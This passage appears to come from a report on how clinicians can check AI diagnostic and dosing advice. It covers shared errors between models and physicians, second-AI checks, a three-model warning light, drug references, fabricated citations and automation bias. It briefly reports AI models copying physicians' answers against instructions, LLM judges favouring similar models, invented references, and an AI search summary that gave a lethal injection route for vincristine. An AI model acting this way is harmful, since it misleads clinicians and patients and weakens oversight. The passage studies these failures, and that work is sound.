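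A colleague who has already seen the AI's answer is no longer judging the case independently. This effect has been measured in the opposite direction, with the clinician influencing the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised version of GPT-4 in a trial with 70 US physicians. The model either gave its opinion first or received the case together with the physician's own answers. In both arms, its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input. According to Amoei and colleagues, a later analysis of 58 sampled cases found that the model reproduced all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

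The analysis was exploratory and used a small sample, but the difference was large. It suggests that telling a checker to think independently works less well than withholding the first answer. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

A wrong input can cause the same error in several otherwise independent sources. Suppose a child weighs 10 kg, but someone has entered the weight in pounds, so the record says 22 kg. At 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, the AI proposes 330 mg instead of 150 mg. A drug reference gives the same dose per kilogram, and a colleague using the recorded weight also calculates 330 mg. These checks would have caught an error in the AI's arithmetic, but only someone who weighs the child, or notices how small the child is, will catch the wrong weight.

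A false history can do similar damage. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems a case in which the patient's history contradicted the image. All seven chose the correct option, but three had misread the image or not analysed it independently of the history. A consultant who hears the same history by telephone, without seeing the patient, could go wrong for the same reason.

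Clinicians can ask two questions about any second source. The first is whether its answer would have changed if the AI's had, which would make it partly a copy. The second is whether a mistake in the AI's input would also mislead the second source, in which case the clinician needs to go back to the patient or the original measurement. Only counting errors can show whether a case is so hard that both sources fail for separate reasons.

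### Counting shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals make this count before they adopt an LLM. Clinicians first diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without AI, the model diagnoses the same cases, and assessors compare both sets of diagnoses with a reference standard. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

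Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Clinicians are therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (9.5% of 7.5%). The actual number is about twice that, so the errors are not independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and the model in this example exceeds that limit.

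That threshold seems too strict as a test of whether clinicians can check the model. Clinicians working alone were right on 60 (80%) of the 75 cases the model got wrong. Complete independence would have raised this only to about 90%. A check that can catch that many errors is worth having, even if its own errors are not statistically independent of the model's.

The count is also hard to do. The researchers calculate that a model whose errors were independent would pass their test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind on a hospital's own cases, so for now clinicians have to judge independence mostly by reasoning about causes.

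Research on written cases gives some idea of how often a physician is right when an LLM is wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five LLMs with physicians who had diagnosed the same 2,133 cases on an online platform. When a model left the correct diagnosis out of its list of five, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Physicians included it in 51% of all cases, so they did worse on the cases that the models missed, as one would expect if the same cases are hard for both. Still, adding one physician's diagnoses to those of all five models improved accuracy.

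The models in that comparison, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. As models improve, their remaining errors may concentrate in cases that are also hard for people. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on four of 40 cases, and most of the physicians, both senior and intermediate, were wrong on the same four, though four errors are too few to establish a rate.

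*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes an AI system that made 31 wrong predictions. On 29 of them, at least one of two endocrinologists made the same wrong prediction. The other endocrinologist may have been right in many of these cases, so the figure probably overstates how often a single colleague would fail to correct the AI. But it suggests that consulting one specialist may not be enough when the question is about a patient's future rather than their present condition.

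### How many errors survive a check

A simple formula connects the independence of a source with how clinicians use it. Suppose that a clinician follows the AI unless a second source gives a reason not to. Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *u* how often the clinician uses the check, *d* the chance that the check is right when the AI is wrong, and *s* the chance that the clinician then follows the check. An error disappears only if the clinician uses the check, the check is right, and the clinician follows it. The share of cases in which an AI error survives is therefore

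*p* × (1 − *u* × *d* × *s*).

The table uses invented figures for an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases and a clinician who follows a correct check 70% of the time (*s* = 0.7).

| Check | *u* | *d* | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10% |
| Good check, used half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.2% |
| Good check, always used | 1 | 0.8 | 4.4% |
| Dependent check, always used | 1 | 0.3 | 7.9% |

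A dependent check leaves more errors than a good check that the clinician uses half as often. Better habits make up for little of the difference. A clinician who always used the dependent check and always followed it when it was right would be left with 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for one who always used a good check but followed it only 70% of the time. A low *d* has the same effect whatever its cause. A colleague who has copied the AI may have a *d* of 0.3, but so may a careful colleague facing a very hard diagnosis, as the physicians in Zöller and colleagues' comparison did. The first colleague should look at the case afresh, while the second needs a test result or a specialist.

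Each letter after *p* refers only to cases in which the AI is wrong. This matters most for *u*, because a nurse who checks half of all alerts may check fewer than half of the wrong ones if they look plausible, or more than half if they seem odd. Hospital statistics on how often staff open a guideline would not show this difference.

The value of 0.7 for *s* is invented but plausible. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, physicians kept their own right answer against a wrong LLM answer in about 65% of cases. They might be more or less willing to side with a reference or a colleague. The formula also counts only the errors that a check removes. A full comparison would have to include the errors a mistaken check adds by turning a clinician away from correct AI advice.

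### Whether another AI can serve as the check

Asking a second AI takes seconds, so it would be easy to do every time. In the formula, *u* could then be close to 1, and the value of the check would depend mainly on *d*.

Asking the same model again is the least promising option. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers to each medical exam question from Qwen3-8B, a small language model. All eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) they were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would make fewer errors, but its repeated answers would still come from the same training. When given counter-evidence from medical texts, the model changed wrong answers more often (14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test) than right ones (3.3% to 5.5%), but most of the wrong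 answers did not change.

Another approach is to have one model play several specialists who discuss the case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tried this with eight models on published hospital cases. In the structured version, the final report scored higher than the main specialist role's opinion on all five criteria they shared. An LLM calibrated against physicians' ratings gave the scores. The researchers measured the quality of the reports but not whether the roles made different mistakes. A better-written report may make a shared mistake harder to spot.

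Models from different companies seem more promising, but they also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a general test of knowledge. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for models with the same maker. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM acting as judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. This is a particular worry if the second AI is asked to rate the first one's advice.

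Studies outside medicine also suggest that different AI models are not independent sources. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' votes on software packages carried only as much information as about 1.6 independent votes. The estimate is based on the number of positive votes per package, which varied about three times as much as it would have with independent models.

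Clinical tests confirm that nearly all models fail on some of the same cases. On the question with the worst results in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models answered wrongly, and 33 made an error that the researchers classed as high-risk. Sharma and colleagues tested seven systems on 32 difficult cases, mostly orthopaedic, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion".

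Their figures suggest that a second system was a poor check mainly because it, too, could rarely solve such difficult cases, and less because the systems were alike. On average, two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% if their errors had been independent. Given the overall pass rate of 21%, this means that when one system failed, another passed about 16% of the time, rather than the 21% expected with independent errors. These rates are weak evidence about routine care, because the researchers chose the cases to defeat AI, had no physicians for comparison, and may sell evaluations based on the set. It is still worrying that systems chose the same wrong options, because a clinician would take their agreement for confirmation.

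Other medical research found more variety in models' mistakes. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst, and its overlap score implies that two models typically shared about 39. The researchers call this low, but if the whole test had 1,000 cases, two random sets of 100 would share only about ten. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed, and every model failed on only a few of them. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that councils of LLMs can improve diagnosis, especially when the individual models are weaker than the best available. In Zöller and colleagues' comparison, five LLMs together included the correct diagnosis more often than any one of them alone.

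Counts of shared errors can also mislead. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, but flaws in the test caused at least some of this agreement.

These findings are compatible because models differ enough that combining them improves average accuracy, but they still fail together on some of the cases where a clinician most needs help. A second AI's disagreement with the first is therefore a good reason for a clinician to look further. Agreement is much weaker evidence, and it should not replace a check against the patient or a source outside both systems.

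### A warning light from three models

The research team that ran the Pakistani trial has since tested whether other models can alert physicians to wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. As in the earlier trial, the physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT, now version 5.1, but this time both groups received planted errors for three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each one, based on the average of ratings by three LLMs from different families.

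*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a planned design in which three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produce a confidence score for the recommendation. The light is red if their average score is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

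Physicians who saw the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers did not know which group each answer came from. The interval includes both trivial and large benefits, but the result is direct evidence that a warning can improve physicians' decisions. The warning also required no effort from them, since the light appeared whenever they opened the recommendation.

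Physicians who saw the light also saw, at the top of the panel, a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. This reminder that the model is fallible may have made them more careful with every recommendation, whatever the colour of the light. A third group shown only the statement would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

The trial also does not show that the three models would catch ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers had planted the errors, so the models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Even GPT-5.1, which was in effect rating altered advice from its own model, could have detected an error that it would not have made itself. GPT-5.1 is more likely to accept an error that ChatGPT makes by itself and, given the research on correlated errors, so are the other two models. The light might then be orange or even green for wrong advice, and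 a physician might trust the advice more than without the light. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how often this happens.

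## Guidelines, drug references and other sources outside the AI

When a red or orange light warns that an AI recommendation may be wrong, the physician still has to find the right answer. Nurses and doctors can consult the patient, the original test result, the drug label, the clinical guideline, the hospital's protocol and the pharmacist. These sources differ in which AI errors they can reveal, and some now rely on AI themselves.

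### What each source can check

AI advice combines facts about one patient with general medical knowledge, and either can be wrong. Suppose an AI recommends amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. If nobody has entered the allergy in the record, a clinician can find the error by asking the patient but not by checking a guideline. If the record lists the allergy but the AI has overlooked that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the clinician can find the error by checking the drug label, while the patient may not know the drugs are related. The clinician therefore has to work out which part of the advice is in doubt before choosing a source.

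| Source | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and bedside measurement | Whether the facts the AI used are true now, such as weight, pulse, symptoms and allergies | Which diagnosis or dose follows from those facts |
| Original record (laboratory report, scan, medication chart) | Whether an AI summary matches what staff recorded | Mistakes that staff made when they recorded it |
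| Drug label or national formulary | Route, usual dose, adjustments, interactions | Whether this patient needs the drug |
| Clinical guideline | Whether the treatment suits the condition | Patients with several conditions, and recent evidence |
| Hospital protocol | Local thresholds, and whom to call | Situations its writers did not expect |
| Pharmacist | Dose, interactions and purpose together | Errors in a record that the pharmacist also uses |

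Some of these sources are based on others. Hospitals usually base their protocols on guidelines. Formularies, which list medicines and their doses, draw heavily on manufacturers' labels. If a protocol and the guideline it is based on both contradict the AI, they count as closer to one objection than two.

Checking the original record matters more as it becomes common to read AI summaries first. A summary might list a patient's potassium level as normal when the latest result was high. Opening the laboratory report takes a few seconds and shows whether the summary matches the result. The report won't show that the blood came from the wrong patient, so the nurse needs a new sample to check for that error.

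### Checking a dose of vincristine

Vincristine is a chemotherapy drug that staff must inject into a vein. Injecting it into the spinal fluid (intrathecal administration) usually kills the patient. In *Why AI Can't Practice Nursing*, Rubin (2025) reports that when she searched Google for "intrathecal vincristine", the AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, described it as a chemotherapy medication given directly into the spinal fluid. A warning that this is almost always fatal appeared only further down the page.

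Rubin is a nursing student writing an opinion piece, and her account is the only evidence of the error. Search summaries also change, so someone who repeats the search may see different text. The error is still plausible because the search phrase paired the drug with the route, and the summary may simply have defined that phrase.

Suppose a nurse is caring for a baby who weighs 9 kg and is 73 cm long, and an AI tool proposes giving 2 mg of vincristine per square metre of body surface intrathecally once a week. The nurse can check the proposal in five steps.

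1. **Route.** Pfizer's *Prescribing Information*, the US label, restricts vincristine to intravenous use, and Pfizer warns that intrathecal administration usually results in death. The product information from MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, carries the same restriction. The nurse stops here, does not give the drug and calls the prescriber. The remaining steps apply to the corrected order.
2. **Weight.** The nurse weighs the baby. Children usually receive 1.5 to 2 mg per square metre, but the label sets a different starting dose, 0.05 mg per kilogram, for those who weigh 10 kg or less. This baby has a body surface of about 0.43 square metres, so the AI's dose comes to 0.85 mg. The label's comes to 0.45 mg, or roughly half.
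3. **Liver function.** The label halves the dose if direct bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears, exceeds 3 mg per 100 ml of blood. The nurse opens the laboratory report. A result of 4 would reduce the dose to about 0.23 mg.
4. **Timing and volume.** The label specifies weekly doses, so the nurse looks up the date of the last one. The solution contains 1 mg per millilitre, which makes 0.45 mg a volume of 0.45 ml. A syringe holding 4.5 ml would reveal a misplaced decimal point.
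5. **Protocol and pharmacist.** The baby's treatment protocol may set another dose for good reason. The nurse should therefore take any discrepancy to the pharmacist and the prescriber instead of substituting the label's figure.

For a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, the nurse would check kidney function in the third step. Clinicians often estimate it with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which gives the creatinine clearance in millilitres per minute:

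(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg per 100 ml), multiplied by 0.85 for women.

An 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL has a clearance of about 24 mL/min. If the label calls for half the usual dose below 30, she needs half. If her weight were entered in pounds, like the child's in the earlier example, the record would show 110 kg and the formula would give 52, so the reduction would seem unnecessary. If the dose were also calculated per kilogram, the wrong weight would multiply it by 2.2, and she would receive 4.4 times the right amount.

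Drug labels can also be wrong. Kuwait Cancer Center reproduces a Health Canada notice that certain lots of vincristine carried incorrect or outdated safety information, including the warning about the route of administration. Such printing errors make a label less accurate, but they are unrelated to an AI's errors. The label is still independent of the AI, and the two would seldom be wrong about the same patient.

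### References that the AI supplies

A clinician who asks the AI for its source instead of looking for one must first check that the source exists. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on topics in neurological intensive care. Of 300 references, 85 (28.3%) matched no publication, and 165 (55%) contained at least some inaccuracy. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models in orthodontics, researchers could not verify any of the citations in 69 of the 457 answers that included them.

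A nurse checking a citation from an AI has to read at least the title of the linked paper, because a working link can lead to an unrelated article. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 citations and gave 33 of the fabricated ones a DOI, the permanent link that identifies a paper. Of those 33 links, 21 led to a real article on an unrelated subject.

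Tools that search a collection of real documents are less likely to invent information. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented citations from every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, an LLM service for clinicians. PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned 31 relevant papers that none of the AI tools found, more than any AI tool contributed alone.

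A wrong answer can still come with a real citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a German Cancer Research Center study of 46 physicians, examined how physicians respond when this happens. The physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook before an LLM answers. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

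After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones over the 736 decisions, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. How they used its advice varied with how they had rated the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
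| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row contains only 48 decisions, so the 34.8% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. That interval still doesn't overlap with the one for the 92%, which starts at 79%.

A more serious limit is that the researchers did not randomise citation support. CORA's answers always came with citations, and the physicians themselves judged whether these were supportive. A physician already half persuaded by an answer may have read its citations more generously, in which case the persuasion caused the rating. Because the study also had no answers without citations for comparison, it does not establish that adding a citation makes physicians follow wrong advice. The paper also mentions experiments with non-experts in which citations raised trust even when researchers had picked them at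 random, which makes a causal effect more likely.

The physicians had reason to take citations seriously. Three of them rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. By these percentages, CORA gave about 24 wrong answers, 11 of which seemed to have support. A rule of distrusting any answer without apparent support would have flagged the other 13 errors, along with 25 of the 168 right answers. Catching 13 of 24 errors gives a *d* of about 0.54 in the earlier formula, which is useful but well below the 0.8 assumed there for a good check.

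The physicians also had little chance to do better, because they saw passages that CORA had selected, without the name of the guideline or textbook, and the researchers had told them not to consult anything else. On a ward, a doctor can open the guideline, search it in their own words and read past the quoted paragraph, where there may well be an exception that makes the advice wrong for the patient.

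### The AI's own explanation

An explanation is less independent than a citation because the model writes all of it, but it could still help a clinician who can spot a faulty step. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

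Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but chance could explain either gain. When GPT-4's preferred diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists with the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those with the single diagnosis and 30.4% for those with the reasoning.

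Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors, but their figures support this only weakly. When the advice was wrong, radiologists did no better with the reasoning than with a diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, they agreed with the diagnosis in 94.0% of cases, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, they should have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty.

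Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on its list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning held up after a statistical adjustment for accuracy, but it was no longer significant when the analysis was limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The step-by-step format also gave a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, which provides little evidence of how radiologists respond to faulty reasoning.

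The result for the list is a clearer warning. The list seems to have discouraged radiologists in this experiment from considering other diagnoses, even though it looks like the work of a doctor who has followed their training and considered several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

Older studies also found no clear benefit from AI explanations. In a vignette study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed hospital clinicians predictions from deliberately biased AI models. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that chance could explain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a map of the regions that had influenced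 the AI raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Reference works and search pages that contain AI

A clinician who checks an AI's answer in an outside reference may still be reading AI output. UpToDate, an online reference work with edited articles on diagnosis and treatment, now also offers answers from a large language model. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* describes the tool as drawing on UpToDate's content. A doctor who checks ChatGPT against this tool is consulting a second AI, though one with better sources. An edited article is a more independent check, because its authors wrote it without seeing the chatbot's answer.

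Researchers at NYU Langone compared UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence with three general chatbots in 2026. TechTarget reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of 500 exam-style questions correctly, GPT 94.2% and Claude 90.2%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The general chatbots also did better on 100 real queries from physicians, where 12 clinicians reviewed the answers without knowing which tool had produced them. According to The Medical Republic's *Ouch*, reviewers flagged 52 errors in OpenEvidence's answers, and UpToDate's tool declined to answer one in five of the real queries.

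A refusal is a fairly mild fault in a tool used for checking, because it sends the doctor on to the edited article, whereas a wrong answer may end the search. The scores also don't show whether the clinical tools fail on the same questions as the chatbots, which matters most for a check. In *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, UpToDate's publisher, argues for testing in real use. The company has an interest in playing down the result, but exam questions are a poor guide to how a tool performs on a ward.

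People who use search engines face the same problem, and may not realise that they are using AI. Rubin quotes a nurse educator who has seen both nurses and patients rely on AI summaries for medical knowledge. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cites an analysis for the New York Times in which these summaries were accurate about 90% of the time, but that figure covers searches in general. AHRQ PSNet summarises an older test of Microsoft's Copilot, whose answers about 50 common drugs were on average 88.7% accurate but only 76.7% complete. When a clinician checks a dose, a missing warning can matter as much as a false statement.

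A Guardian investigation in January 2026 found misleading health advice in Google's AI summaries. *Google AI accused of giving incorrect medical advice that could be fatal* (Minh Nga, 2026) describes one that told patients with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that Google then removed the summaries for two searches about normal liver test results. But eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* reports that slightly different wording still produced them, so removing summaries for individual searches can't cover all the ways people ask a question.

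Ordinary search results can be a better check than the AI summary above them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition* reports that the AI Overview described a disease as real when a writer had invented it as satire. A regular search turned up the spoof paper that the summary apparently drew on. The article also notes that ChatGPT's search tool identified the disease as satire, so not all AI search tools made this mistake. A nurse can avoid the problem by going straight to the formulary's own site.

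### Invented references in the research literature

AI can also affect the papers that reference works depend on. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published in The Lancet in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found that 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, cited publications that don't exist. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

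Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit could not determine the cause. Besides careless use of AI, Practical Neurology lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake studies, as possible explanations.

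Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, report a far higher figure. They measured the share of cited titles that match no known publication and subtracted the share that was normal before LLMs. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. Papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so this is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers.

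Most of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, and a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. Zhao and colleagues included such references but estimated a total without confirming individual fakes, so part of their excess could have another cause. Both audits show a steep rise in invented references from mid-2024. Peer review seems to remove few of them. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

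Fake references pose an indirect risk to a nurse checking a dose, because they do not make the dose on a drug label wrong but could bring unsound evidence into guidelines. Columbia Nursing reports that some of the invented references already appear in systematic reviews, the surveys of evidence on which guideline panels rely. Unsound evidence also reached guidelines before LLMs. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* points out that retracted trials have entered thousands of pooled analyses and hundreds of guideline documents, and that only a small minority of the affected reviews are later corrected.

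AI-assisted prose is far more common than invented references. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked words that LLMs overuse and estimated that 89% of papers in PubMed Central showed signs of LLM writing or editing by December 2025. Many authors use an LLM only to improve their English, so the figure doesn't measure how many papers are wrong. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. A doctor who uses a recent paper to check a chatbot's answer should therefore give more weight to the methods and data than to the interpretation, which is sound practice in any case.

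### When the network or the AI is down

Even an excellent reference doesn't help a nurse who can't open it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Nursing Education and Practice*, Cross and Buxton urge nurses to have a backup plan for power and internet outages and to know whom to contact. They give no data on how often outages happen or how they affect care, so planning has to start from what each source needs in order to work.

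A network outage can make a chatbot, an online formulary and a protocol on the hospital's intranet unavailable at once, even if their content is different. Staff can still examine the patient, use battery-powered or manual measuring devices, read printed protocols and the drug's packaging, and ask any colleague within walking distance. They can also call the pharmacist if the telephones work. The label on a vincristine vial, which DrugCentral reproduces, includes the words "For IV Use Only", so the most important fact about the drug is available without the network. The vial does not give the dosing rules for small children or patients with high bilirubin, so for those the nurse needs the full prescribing information on paper or stored on a device.

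Printed material goes out of date, as the Canadian labels did, so a hospital that keeps printed dosing tables for its most dangerous drugs should date them and make someone responsible for replacing them. Patient data are harder to back up. A printout from the start of the shift with each patient's weight, allergies, medicines and latest results would be enough for most dose checks, but would miss any later changes.

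If only the AI fails, the references still work but the alerts stop. A dashboard without alerts looks the same whether every patient is stable or the software has crashed. The display should show when the software is off, so that nurses know to look for deteriorating patients themselves.

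## Whether clinicians check, and when

A drug reference can catch an AI's errors only if someone reads it, even if it is accurate, independent of the AI and open on the next screen. In the formula introduced earlier, clinicians may fail to use the check when the AI is wrong (a low *u*), or use it and still follow the AI (a low *s*). The most detailed evidence on both comes from an experiment with ordinary medication alerts, which predates LLMs.

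### A drug reference within easy reach

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictitious patients. Each patient had a list of medicines to order, one of which was unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

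For three of the patients, the prescribing software's alerts were off, and the students knew this. For another three, the software correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For the rest, it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and a false warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check in the built-in drug reference and trust it over the alerts. Students could open the reference from the medication chart, the order screen or the alert itself.

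| Alerts | Prescribed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. But the students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though the reference contained the right answer and they had been told to consult it.

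The students had little experience of prescribing and missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines without alerts, so these rates can't be generalized to qualified doctors. The alerts were also short, scripted warnings, whereas an LLM gives fluent reasons for its advice, which could make a mistake easier to spot or easier to believe.

### Looking but not seeing

The software logged each visit to the drug reference. A later analysis of these logs, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), found that students opened at least one reference page in about 65% of the scenarios it covered, and that 11 of the 120 students never opened any. Fewer students looked up the unsafe medicine when the software failed to flag it than when the alerts were off. Students who used the reference spent 34% of their time in it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with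 correct ones.

Many students opened the right page and still made the error. When the software had failed to flag the unsafe medicine, 46% of the students who looked it up still prescribed it. After a false warning, 46% of those who looked up the medicine withheld it, although the page contradicted the warning. A pharmacist had checked that the pages gave clear and sufficient information. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and cite earlier human-factors studies in which people followed a faulty machine after viewing all the information they needed to find the fault. A related term is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is elsewhere.

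Even with the alerts off, 35% of students who looked up the unsafe medicine missed the problem, which they could find only by connecting one statement in the reference with one fact in the patient's history. The wrong alerts may therefore account for only about 11 of the 46 percentage points, although the students who chose to look may have differed between conditions. Hasty reading probably contributed too, since students who made errors spent a smaller share of their time in the reference.

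These figures give rough values for the formula. When the software failed to flag the unsafe medicine, only about 23% of students avoided the error. Among those who opened the right page, 54% avoided it, so *s* was about 0.54, lower than the 0.7 assumed earlier. It follows that no more than about 42% of all students opened that page, so *u* was at most 0.42. If every student had opened the page and read it no better than those who did, nearly half would still have made the error. Reminding people to look things up can therefore solve only part of the problem. Writing down a precise question first, such as "Is this drug safe with his kidney function?", might help, but neither paper tested this.

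### How clinicians check LLMs

Several newer studies of LLMs rely on clinicians' own accounts of what they do. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used a chatbot for clinical documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70% of its drafts line by line. Thirty-six of them (64%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

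Users who trusted chatbots more tended to check less, with a correlation of −0.31. Trust may reduce checking, or people who check more may find more errors and lose trust. The 70% figure may well be too high, because respondents estimated it themselves and knew what a careful professional ought to answer.

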